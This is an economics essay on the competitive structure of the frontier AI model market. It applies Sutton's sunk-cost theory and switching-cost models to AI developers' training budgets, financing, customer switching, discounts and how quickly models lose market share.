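In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why costs in some industries keep up with sales. Technology fixes some sunk costs. An efficient flour mill, for example, costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so a large country has room for more mills. Firms choose other sunk costs, such as advertising and research, which Sutton called endogenous. If buyers reward quality, an improvement brings in more money in a larger market, so firms have reason to spend more on it.

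Sutton's argument can be put in numbers by assuming, as Cournot did, that firms choose how much to produce. This assumption suits sellers who book computing capacity years ahead. If buyers spend a fixed total of *S* a year, each of *N* equal firms earns *S*/*N*² after the cost of serving customers but before the cost of training. When *S* is $16 billion, four firms earn $1 billion each, exactly enough to pay for $1 billion of training a year. A fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to $0.64 billion, so it stays out. If *S* grows to $160 billion and training still costs $1 billion, there is room for twelve firms.

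Now let the firms choose how good their models are. Suppose that making a model *k* times as useful multiplies its training cost by *k* to the power *β*. In Sutton's model, the number of firms in a large market settles where

*N* + 1/*N* = 2 + *β*/2

The number of firms does not depend on the size of the market, *S*. If *β* is 4.5, so that doubling a model's usefulness takes about 23 times the training budget, there are four firms whether buyers spend $16 billion or $160 billion. In the larger market each firm spends $10 billion on training instead of $1 billion, and its model is about two-thirds more useful.

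In the larger market, a fifth firm could still train a model for $1 billion, but the model would be only 60 per cent as useful as the leaders'. The leaders charge $2.67 per million tokens in this example, so buyers would pay the newcomer at most $1.60, less than the $2 it costs to serve them.

Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could support many firms when advertising mattered little, but a few firms dominated even in the largest countries when it mattered a lot, as with breakfast cereals. Frontier AI looks more like breakfast cereal, with a handful of developers whose budgets grow with their sales.

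The example makes two assumptions that don't hold well for AI. It assumes that every model costs the same to run, although a small model is much cheaper to run than a large one. It also assumes that all buyers value quality equally, but a company that only wants to sort its email may gain nothing from a better model. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), discusses industries that split into segments with different needs. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquid through pipes, do a lot of research, but many survive because a meter designed for one use is often no good for another. If AI splits up like that, the leaders' budgets will protect them only among customers who need the best model.

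### How latecomers save money

Better chips and software keep reducing the cost of a given amount of training. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending still rises because usage grows faster than costs fall. Cheaper computing helps a latecomer match last year's model, but the leaders can use the same savings to build a better one.

A latecomer can also skip experiments that others have already done. Developers publish some of their methods, employees change jobs, and a successful product at least proves that something is possible. About 90 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A rival that knew all the results of that work could in principle produce the same models for $500 million instead of $5 billion.

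Such a rival should spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs than OpenAI does. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax does, while Z.ai's share is about the same as OpenAI's. They consider the evidence inconclusive, since it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

Distillation lowers the cost barrier further. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, they would have cost about $650,000, less than half a per cent of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. The developer still has to train a model capable of learning from the answers, and it depends on someone else having built a better one. Developers of closed models also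 forbid distillation and shut down accounts they catch doing it, which makes it harder but hasn't stopped it.

Together these savings have let several firms get close to the frontier. In July 2026, Moonshot and Alibaba announced Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 within days of each other. In *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, Gryc (2026) describes both models as "allegedly close" to Anthropic's Fable 5 and concludes that developers with only a model to sell are in danger.

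China's six leading AI firms have models nearly as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but so far they together earn only about a tenth as much from AI, according to Epoch AI's revenue figures. Lower prices in China and foreign buyers' distrust of Chinese suppliers probably explain part of the gap.

### Whom the barrier stops

Training frontier models can be too expensive even for a well-funded start-up. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion by the time Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. It had a capable model and a chatbot, but no business large enough to pay for the next few rounds of training.

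The large cloud firms can afford to train models. Axios puts the expected capital spending of the largest data-centre owners at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Anthropic's entire computing bill, at its third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, is less than 6 per cent of that. However, Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, so they would have to fund more of it from savings or borrowing. Even then, they could drop many other projects before they had to stop training models.

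The technology analyst Benedict Evans told a London conference in May 2025 that AI developers had no moat, or lasting defence against competitors, except access to capital. Evans said that models were becoming commodities and that anyone with enough money could build a competitive one, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*. The example was DeepSeek, whose costs were estimated at $1.6 billion.

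Elon Musk's xAI supports part of this view. The company started in 2023, raised about $12 billion in 2024 and had a model near the top of the public rankings by February 2025. The money bought machines and a good model, but customers were harder to get. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity in two of its computing clusters to Anthropic, a competitor with more demand, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

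If Evans is right, the cost of training protects developers such as OpenAI from most start-ups but not from Google. It could even put them at a disadvantage, because Google can pay for training out of its advertising profits, while a smaller provider has to keep raising money from investors.

### Where Anthropic's money comes from

Investors have readily provided money so far. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic sold $81.31 billion of shares in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The company was also raising $26 billion privately at the same price from buyers including Alphabet and Microsoft, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

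The company's commitments are much larger. Anthropic has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The public share sale covers 9 per cent of that. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Together, the public sale, the private sale and the cash on hand come to about $238 billion, or 27 per cent of the commitments.

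Customers will have to pay most of the rest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, a rate of nearly $68 billion a year, and its commitments average about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years. It could afford that average from current revenue if it had few other costs, but it is counting on growth. Dina reports that in September, when the commitments totalled $518 billion, about 80 per cent of that sum was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

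These contracts weaken one of Gryc's arguments. Gryc says that a developer that rents its machines has costs that rise with its sales, while an owner's costs are mostly fixed, so only the owner's margin grows with use. But a renter that has to pay for machines whether or not it uses them also has fixed costs, so its margin also grows with use and shrinks when demand falls.

Anthropic also made long commitments before it had the revenue to support them. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the programme. Lenders had provided this money largely because Anthropic promised to lease the finished equipment, and much of it was in place before Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026.

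However, other companies helped Anthropic raise this money by taking on some of the risk. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for computing equipment, and Google partly guaranteed the rent on the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supported, but wanted 8.5 per cent on the other $4.5 billion. The lenders of that $4.5 billion also get repaid later, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates. Still, some investors were willing to risk a default without Broadcom's protection.

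Access to capital also affects what a developer pays for computing. Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. A start-up that cannot commit to a multi-year contract would always have to pay the higher rate.

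This record fits Evans's view less well than the size of the sums suggests. Anthropic could raise so much because sales of Claude were growing quickly and investors expected that to continue. Its access to capital depends on having a product that people want, whereas Google could pay for several failed models from its own funds. If Anthropic had a poor model for a year, it would lose sales and find it more expensive to raise money, while still owing most of its computing bills.

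### Developers that spend less

The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have not tried to match these budgets. Cohere raised $500 million in August 2025, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing a year later, Cohere's money would have lasted less than five days and Mistral's less than three weeks. Cohere designed its Command A model, released in March 2025, to run on two processors so that companies could install it on their own machines.

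A firm that spends less on training needs fewer customers to recover the cost. In the running example, a firm that spends $50 million on a model can recover the money in a year with 2.5 per cent of the market by adding $4 per million tokens to its price, the same amount as a firm that spends $1 billion and has half the market. It needs buyers for whom the cheaper model is good enough, and there are many. But if $50 million is enough to train a useful model, the firm has to expect competition from everyone else who can raise that much, and some of them will give their models away.

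## How hard is it for customers to switch?

A customer will move to a rival's equally good, cheaper model only if the savings exceed the switching cost, which is everything the customer must spend or risk to change suppliers. For a product built on a language model, most of that cost is staff time.

### Moving a product to another model

An insurer whose software uses a model to read claims would start switching providers by changing the endpoint (the address to which the software sends its requests), the access key and the name of the model. This takes minutes if the new provider accepts requests in the same format. Google, Anthropic and most hosts of open-weight models offer endpoints that accept OpenAI's format, which has become a common standard.

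The insurer then has to revise its prompts. Its staff may have spent months finding wording that stops the old model from inventing a missing policy number, and the new model may need different warnings or none. The insurer also has to adapt its tool calls, in which the model replies with a structured instruction, such as the name of a database search and a customer number, and the insurer's software carries it out and returns the result. Providers format these instructions differently. Models also differ in how readily they use tools and how well they recover from errors, which reformatting the instructions doesn't fix.

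If the insurer fine-tuned the old model, paying for extra training on its own examples, the adjusted weights usually stay with the old provider. The insurer keeps the examples but has to pay for the training again, if the new provider offers fine-tuning.

Testing is often the largest engineering job in switching models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 old claims with known answers, and the old model gets 960 right while the new one gets 970. The new model may get 30 claims right that the old one got wrong, but get 20 wrong that the old one got right, and the insurer has to check whether those 20 matter. A company without such a test set must build one or risk switching without it.

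The security team then checks where the provider stores the insurer's text and for how long, and the purchasing department negotiates the contract. Data terms can matter as much as the quality of the model's answers. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's weaker third quarter of 2026.

Routing services have made the first steps of switching easy. OpenRouter gives developers a single API for hundreds of models (Fradkin, 2025, *Demand for LLMs*). It can send each request to whichever provider is cheapest or fastest at that moment, and developers can name a fallback model. But a routing service doesn't rewrite the insurer's prompts or check the new model's answers, and it adds another company to the security review.

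Large companies are also doing less of the work that tied them to one model. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a survey of 100 executives for the venture firm a16z. The survey found large companies moving from fine-tuning towards better prompts and routing between models. Some of the testing isn't really a switching cost, because developers retire old models and even customers who stay have to retest from time to time. Including a rival's model in the comparison takes little extra work.

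### What a moving cost is worth to the seller

Paul Klemperer analyzed how switching costs affect prices in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), and he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the subject in a handbook chapter twenty years later. Switching costs let a seller charge existing customers more than a rival would. Because this makes existing customers valuable, sellers also compete harder for new ones.

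Suppose a customer buys 10 billion tokens a year and would have to spend $30,000 to switch, roughly the cost of two engineers for a month. If it wants to recover that money within a year, it will pay up to $3 more per million tokens than a rival charges before it leaves. If it can wait two years, it will pay only $1.50 more. A customer that buys 100 billion tokens a year, with the same switching cost and a one-year limit, will pay only $0.30 more per million tokens.

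Moving can also cost large users more, depending on how many products their tokens come from. Ten separate products, each with its own prompts and tests, might cost $300,000 to move, which brings the tolerable premium back to $3. A single product with ten times as many users still costs about $30,000 to move. The customers most likely to leave over price are therefore those that send a very large number of tokens through a few products.

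Falling prices make small customers less likely to switch, because they have less to save. Closed models on OpenRouter averaged $0.52 per million tokens in October 2026, so a customer using 10 billion tokens a year would spend $5,200. Even if a rival charged nothing, that customer would need almost six years to recover a $30,000 switching cost.

Switching costs can also stop a price war. In the earlier example, two firms with identical models shared the market at $6 until one of them cut its price by a cent. If switching costs every customer $3 per unit, a firm has to charge less than $3 to attract its rival's customers. It would then earn less than $500 million from the whole market, so it does better to keep its price at $6 and earn $1 billion from half the market. If switching costs only $0.30 per unit, undercutting remains profitable until the price falls to $2.60.

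That calculation assumes that each firm charges everybody the same price. A firm that can offer private discounts to its rival's customers doesn't have to cut prices for its own, so it will poach at any price above the $2 cost of service. Its rival then has to charge its own customers less.

| Moving cost per million tokens | Highest price safe from undercutting, same price for everyone | Years to repay $1bn | Highest safe price with private discounts | Years to repay $1bn |
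|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $2.60 | 6.7 | $2.30 | 13.3 |
| $3.00 | $8.00 | 0.7 | $5.00 | 1.3 |

New customers get a better deal. If the 10,000-unit customer will pay $5 a unit in its second year because moving is expensive, it will bring in $30,000 more than it costs to serve that year. Two equal sellers would bid up to that amount to sign it. The winner could give away the first year's tokens, which cost $20,000 to serve, and add $10,000 in credits. Over two years the customer would pay $40,000, the same as the cost of serving it, so the seller would make nothing from the lock-in.

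When switching is hard, sellers can win customers with low prices and charge them more later, which Farrell and Klemperer call bargain-then-ripoff pricing. They conclude that switching costs more often weaken competition than strengthen it, because the early bargains usually don't make up for the later prices. In a fast-growing market, though, sellers have more to gain from winning new customers than from overcharging existing ones. Low prices now are therefore weak evidence that customers will be able to leave easily when growth slows.

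### Using several models at once

Customers can use a second provider without leaving the first, which is called multihoming. This makes switching later easier because the code, contract and security approval are already in place. In a survey described by Wang and colleagues, 81 per cent of companies were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier.

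Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has firmer figures because it tracks its American customers' payments for AI. Its index covers more than 85,000 businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product in a given month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 56.8 per cent paid for AI of any kind (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

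The shares for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent, so at least 28.6 per cent of businesses must have paid both. That is half of the businesses that paid for AI, and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. Many may use the two for different purposes, such as ChatGPT for office staff and Claude for engineers, and those businesses would still have work to do before replacing one with the other.

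Switching between models on OpenRouter takes almost no effort. Fradkin used its public figures on 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to compare the use of competing models before and after three releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users within weeks, without visibly taking them from competitors.

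Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained popular although it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also scored higher on a programming test, with 72.9 per cent to Claude's 60.4. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by editing a name in their code, so technical difficulty explains little of this loyalty. Fradkin suggests that buyers see differences that the tests don't measure, or that some coding tools work better with Claude.

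The study covers a short period, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was released only about two weeks before it ended, at first in a free version with usage limits. Fradkin also had no price changes to study, so the data don't show how many customers would leave if Claude became more expensive. People who use a routing service are probably more willing to switch than most customers.

Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used several models. Two of them, Cline and Roo Code, are programming tools that let users choose the model, so the mix within these apps could come from programmers who each use only one. The finding is better evidence that users prefer different models than that companies split their work among several.

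### Customers who moved for a discount

In October 2026, The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* named several companies that had moved work to OpenAI after it undercut Anthropic. At Rippling, a maker of human-resources software, Anthropic's models did 57 per cent of the engineers' coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16 per cent. By October, OpenAI's share had risen to 52 per cent and Anthropic's had fallen to 18 per cent. Rippling's chief executive said the company wanted to cut costs and had found OpenAI cheaper.

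Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives more detail from the report. Replit, whose app lets people build software with AI, had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic refused to extend an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spending more. OpenAI then offered more than 30 per cent off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI.

Replit needed hours to change its code and a few days to move its products, less time than it had spent negotiating its earlier contract with Anthropic. Even if switching had cost $1 million, a discount of $30 million a year would have repaid it in under two weeks. Anthropic was asking an existing customer for better terms, as the theory predicts, but Replit's switching cost was far too low to support those terms.

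Other deals seem aimed more at future loyalty. According to Sina Finance's *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著 多家Anthropic客户编码* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, some company founders usually got 20 to 30 per cent off list prices. OpenAI offered the training company DataCamp 40 per cent off models for its internal development work if it also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a program that uses a model to write, run and correct software with little supervision. A team that has got used to a coding agent may be harder to win back.

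Atomicwork, which automates IT support, still expected to spend about $2 million this year on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But it was training new engineers on OpenAI's Codex, helped by free credits, and expected to spend almost $300,000 on it, up from almost nothing. Its existing engineers could keep using Claude Code while OpenAI competed to win over the new ones. Another startup had OpenAI engineers in a shared chat channel fixing problems with Codex as they arose, so OpenAI was doing some of the work of switching.

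A customer can also get a lower price without leaving. One American bank had begun to move some work to Claude when OpenAI doubled the bank's ChatGPT seats to 500 for the same $40,000 a year, halving the price to less than $7 per seat per month. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports new discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and others as customers become choosier.

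These examples come from reporting on OpenAI's successes, and they don't show how many customers turned its discounts down. Price also wasn't the only thing that changed, and a discount works better when the cheaper model is also improving. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality that summer, when users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

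Replit is also an unusually easy customer to move. It resells model access inside its own app, so every dollar it saves on tokens adds directly to its margin. Some other large customers have reasons to leave that no discount would remove. The coding app Cursor has been moving business away from Anthropic since June, when it was bought by SpaceX, which has its own Grok models. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar effort by two companies that train their own models.

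### Who has enough to gain

Most businesses spend too little on AI for a discount to justify a difficult switch. Kharazian reports that the median company in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month. At that rate, a company with 100 employees would spend just under $20,000 a year. A 30 per cent discount would save it about $5,900, enough to pay for a few days of an engineer's time and perhaps a meeting with a lawyer.

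The median company in the top 1 per cent of spenders spends $10,200 per employee per month, or $12.2 million a year for a company of the same size. The same discount would save it about $3.7 million a year, enough to pay a team of engineers to manage the move. The top 1 per cent provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses in Ramp's data. The two firms may therefore earn most of their revenue from the minority of customers that have good reason to leave over price.

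Customer counts barely reflect moves like Rippling's, because a company that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI counts once for each, whether it gives Anthropic 57 per cent of its coding work or 18. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in April 2026, according to *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), and led by 41 per cent to 39 in May, according to *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026). In August, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the newer data had turned in OpenAI's favour. But by October both companies had a larger share of businesses than in May.

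Spending is a better guide. In October, token spending by Ramp's customers grew 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic, although Anthropic was gaining customers faster. Ramp's figures cover only American companies that use its services, and they probably miss some purchases of Claude through cloud marketplaces, because those payments go to the cloud firm.

### Two investors, two market leaders

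Market-share surveys do not show clearly who is gaining customers, since two from the same winter put different companies first. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025 at 40 per cent and OpenAI's at 27 per cent. The a16z survey, published in January 2026, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, as both disclose, so each firm's figures favour a company it partly owns.

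The two firms were also measuring different markets. The a16z survey covered 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, all from a list of the world's 2,000 largest. It left out startups, including the coding startups that buy huge numbers of tokens. The surveyed companies spent an average of about $7 million on models, so one contract the size of Replit's would equal the spending of 14 of them.

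That difference matters but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose OpenAI had 56 per cent of spending by large companies and 27 per cent of the whole market. Large companies could then account for at most 48 per cent of all spending, and only if no other business bought anything from OpenAI. If OpenAI had a more plausible 10 per cent of other businesses' spending, large companies would account for just 37 per cent of the total.

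Different definitions may explain some of the remaining difference between the two figures. Menlo counted only spending on APIs, whereas the a16z figure is a share of each company's budget for models, which may include other ways of buying them. The a16z respondents also came from a vendor's database instead of a random sample, and reported their own spending. The a16z figure is more relevant to who leads among large, established companies, but Menlo's is closer to the revenue an API provider competes for.

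Wang and colleagues conclude that switching costs are rising because many of OpenAI's customers in a survey still use its older models, often because they adopted them early and the models still "work well enough". These customers may be staying out of inertia, or because they are satisfied and their bills are small. In the same survey, Anthropic had made the largest gains of any developer since May 2025, so inertia had not kept large companies from trying a competitor.

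Menlo's figures for 2026 show how quickly the shares can change. Anthropic rose to 55 per cent and OpenAI to 31, while Google fell from 21 per cent to 9 despite owning a large cloud. Google could have lost this share without losing any customers, because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI rose 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's sales more than doubled despite its smaller share.

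### Ninefold growth without long contracts

Anthropic's customers are free to leave, but they are spending far more than before. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment and that customers can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. Yet Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent.

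Net revenue retention compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. It counts customers who have left as paying nothing and excludes new customers. A figure of 100 per cent means that increased spending by those who stayed exactly made up for the losses. At 900 per cent, the group pays nine times as much as it did a year earlier.

Suppose ten customers each paid a provider $100 last year and bought no AI from anyone else. All three outcomes below produce the same retention figure.

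| What happened during the year | Customers who stay | AI spending per remaining customer | Share that goes to the provider | Provider's revenue | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody left | 10 | $900 | 100% | $9,000 | 900% |
| Four customers left | 6 | $1,500 | 100% | $9,000 | 900% |
| Everyone moved half their work | 10 | $1,800 | 50% | $9,000 | 900% |

A company in the third row has a serious competitor, but its retention figure doesn't show this. If total spending per customer had grown by only 20 per cent while every customer moved half their work, the figure would be 60 per cent. Fast growth can hide a lot of switching, which becomes a crisis when growth stops.

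Rippling could be an example. The share of its coding work done with Anthropic's models fell from 57 per cent to 18 per cent. If its total coding work more than tripled in the meantime and prices did not change, Anthropic would be earning more from Rippling than before, and Rippling would look like a growing account in the retention figure.

The 900 per cent figure is still good news for Anthropic. Customers who could have left with little notice spent far more instead, which they would hardly have done if the product had disappointed them. But the figure reflects their growing demand for AI as well as their preference for Claude, and business spending on AI was soaring everywhere that year.

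Anthropic depends heavily on its large accounts. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none exceeded 10 per cent.

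The five largest customers account for a shrinking share of revenue. They generated 21 per cent in the third quarter and 25 per cent over the first nine months, which implies about 29 per cent in the first half if the group stayed the same. Their spending still grew in dollars. Their share may have fallen because some of them moved work elsewhere, or only because thousands of smaller accounts grew faster.

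Contracts guarantee relatively little of this income. On 30 September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, up from $10.8 billion in June. That equals about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months under its own purchase contracts and leases.

Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers companies cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend and can't be cancelled. A customer that signs one and then finds a better model still owes the minimum, even if a compatible API makes switching technically easy. Signing makes sense only if the discount is worth more to the customer than the freedom to move to OpenAI or another provider.

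Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long-term contracts. Fireblocks finance chief Michael Levine told Axios in June that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because another provider could overtake all the others.

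## What is a better model worth, and for how long?

A customer that is free to leave may still stay because its provider's model does the work better. How much extra the customer will pay depends on what the work is worth and how often a rival's model would get it wrong.

Suppose a company uses a model to fix small software bugs. A successful fix is worth $10 and a failed one is worth nothing, and each attempt uses half a million tokens. One model succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, so an attempt is worth $8 on average with the better model and $7 with the other. The company will pay up to $1 more per attempt for the better model, or $2 more per million tokens.

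In the running example, buyers want 500 trillion tokens a year. A developer with half of that market would earn $500 million a year from the $2 premium. If its rival caught up after three months, the developer would have earned $125 million from the premium. Repaying $1 billion of training from the premium alone would take two years.

The same ten-point gap can be worth more. If each failed fix also wastes $5 of an engineer's time, the premium rises to $3 per million tokens. If the better model needs only 400,000 tokens per attempt and the rival charges $2 per million, the company will pay up to $5 per million for the better one.

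Small differences in accuracy also add up over long jobs. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a twenty-step job without a mistake in 82 per cent of attempts. At 98 per cent per step, that falls to 67 per cent. Narrow leads in public rankings are therefore a poor guide to what buyers will pay. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent in March 2026, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent. Those leads could be worth a great deal to a company running a coding agent for hours, but nothing to one sorting email.

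### Room for a second-best model

If every buyer had the same $10 task, the better developer could take the whole market. Even if its rival cut its price to $2 per million tokens, the cost of serving them, buyers would still choose the better model at just under $4.

In 1982 Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that two sellers whose products differ in quality can both charge more than cost if some buyers value quality more than others. Their paper gives the standard theory of vertical differentiation, in which one product is simply better than another.

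Suppose task values are spread evenly across the market from $5 to $15. The ten-point gap is then worth $1 per million tokens to buyers with $5 tasks and $3 to buyers with $15 tasks. If each developer sets its most profitable price given the other's, the better model sells for $3.67 per million tokens and its rival for $2.33. Buyers whose tasks are worth more than $6.67 choose the better model. Its developer sells five-sixths of the tokens and earns $694 million a year above the cost of serving, while the rival developer earns $28 million.

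The rival makes little money but has a reason not to copy the leader exactly. If its model also succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the two would be selling the same thing, and a price war would push both their prices down to $2.

Several levels of quality can coexist only if the value of buyers' tasks varies enough. If all tasks were worth between $8 and $12, the better developer would charge $3.60 and win every customer, even against a rival selling at cost. Language models have an unusually wide range of uses, from tagging photographs to writing software, so the market probably has room for several levels.

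### How quickly a model loses its customers

A model's weights don't wear out, so when a model loses customers, the cause is usually a better or cheaper alternative. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models on OpenRouter lose customers this way.

They followed 358 models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They rebuilt OpenRouter's weekly figures from 437 archived copies of its web pages, except for the last 22 weeks, which came from its data service. They calculated each model's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price. To compare quality, they combined results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale.

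The study tracks each model's share of all paid revenue, starting about four weeks after release to give customers time to try it. Sixty-two models ranked in the top tenth of those on sale when they were released. The typical one lost half its share in the first twelve weeks of tracking, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96 per cent in a year. Developers usually announced a model's retirement eleven months after release, when it had 2.5 per cent of its peak share left.

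The speed varies with the type of work. The last column below uses the study's estimates to show the effect of a quality lead of one standard deviation, which is about how much the best models improve in a year.

| Use on OpenRouter | Share of classified tokens | Time for a leading model to lose half its share | Effect of a one-year quality lead on a model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 21 times larger |
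| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 8 times larger |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 6 times larger |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 9 times larger |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 9 times larger |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 5 times larger |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline in the first year | 6 times larger |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 2 times larger |

Programmers reward quality most, so they also leave soonest when something better arrives. Zhang and colleagues express this as a formula. The share a model keeps after a year is

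exp(−*θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*)

where *θ* is buyers' sensitivity to quality, *s* is the model's own share of the market and *g* is the yearly improvement in its rivals. Across OpenRouter *θ* is 2.74, *g* is 1.03 and a typical leading model has a share of 1.6 per cent. The formula gives 0.06, a loss of 94 per cent in a year, which is close to the measured decline. It works less well for single uses. Translation should have lost half its share in about 22 weeks, perhaps because customers there were still adopting new models long after release.

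To find out where a leading model's lost share went, the researchers used models that were at least 26 weeks old and had unchanged prices as a baseline. They assumed that the appeal of these models stayed constant, so any fall in their share had to come from better alternatives. They estimated that newer models from rival developers accounted for 84 per cent of the share a leading model lost, the developer's own newer models for 14 per cent, and price cuts on older models for almost none.

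How much of the loss is due to rivals' models, rather than the developer's own newer ones, is less certain than how fast it happens. Estimates of the rivals' share range from 53 to 90 per cent, depending on the measure. If customers prefer to upgrade within one developer's range, as many probably do, the developer's own newer models account for about a third of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic had replaced its own product, although comparable rival models also came out in those weeks.

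### From market share to money

A model can earn a steady income from a falling share of a growing market. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than near its launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the large developers. If its paid revenue had grown only as fast as their total revenue, the same model's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

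Zhang and colleagues also calculate a model's lifetime revenue, discounting later income at 10 per cent a year. In a market that isn't growing, the total equals 0.4 years of revenue at the rate the model reaches a month after launch. The total rises to 0.65 years if the market grows about 4.5-fold a year, and to 1.2 years at OpenRouter's growth rate.

With the $500-million-a-year premium from the bug-fixing example, these figures give lifetime earnings of $200 million, $325 million and $600 million, none of which is enough to repay $1 billion. A developer also earns something on its sales beyond the quality premium, at least while it can avoid a price war. By the study's estimate, a developer with a 60 per cent gross margin needs a model that cost $1 billion to bring in yearly revenue of about $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion within a month of launch, if its sales grow about as fast as the large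 developers' have. A company the size of Anthropic can reach that figure, but not one the size of Mistral.

Whether a developer looks profitable also depends on how quickly its models are assumed to lose value. The researchers treated 2025 spending on computing for research as an investment and counted a year's loss of value as a cost. If all of that spending went into models that lose 96 per cent of their value a year, OpenAI fell $3.2 billion short of covering its costs and Anthropic $1.6 billion, before paying staff. At the 33 per cent rate that US government statisticians use for software written in-house, both companies had a small surplus. The true figure lies between the two, because research also produces reusable methods and data.

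The study is less reliable on how much extra buyers will pay for a better model. Its main estimate implies that the same buyers would pay about 50 times as much for a model one year better, which is hard to believe. The estimate that best fits developers' actual margins implies about four times as much. List prices changed too rarely to settle the question, and the authors say they found only a range for buyers' sensitivity to price.

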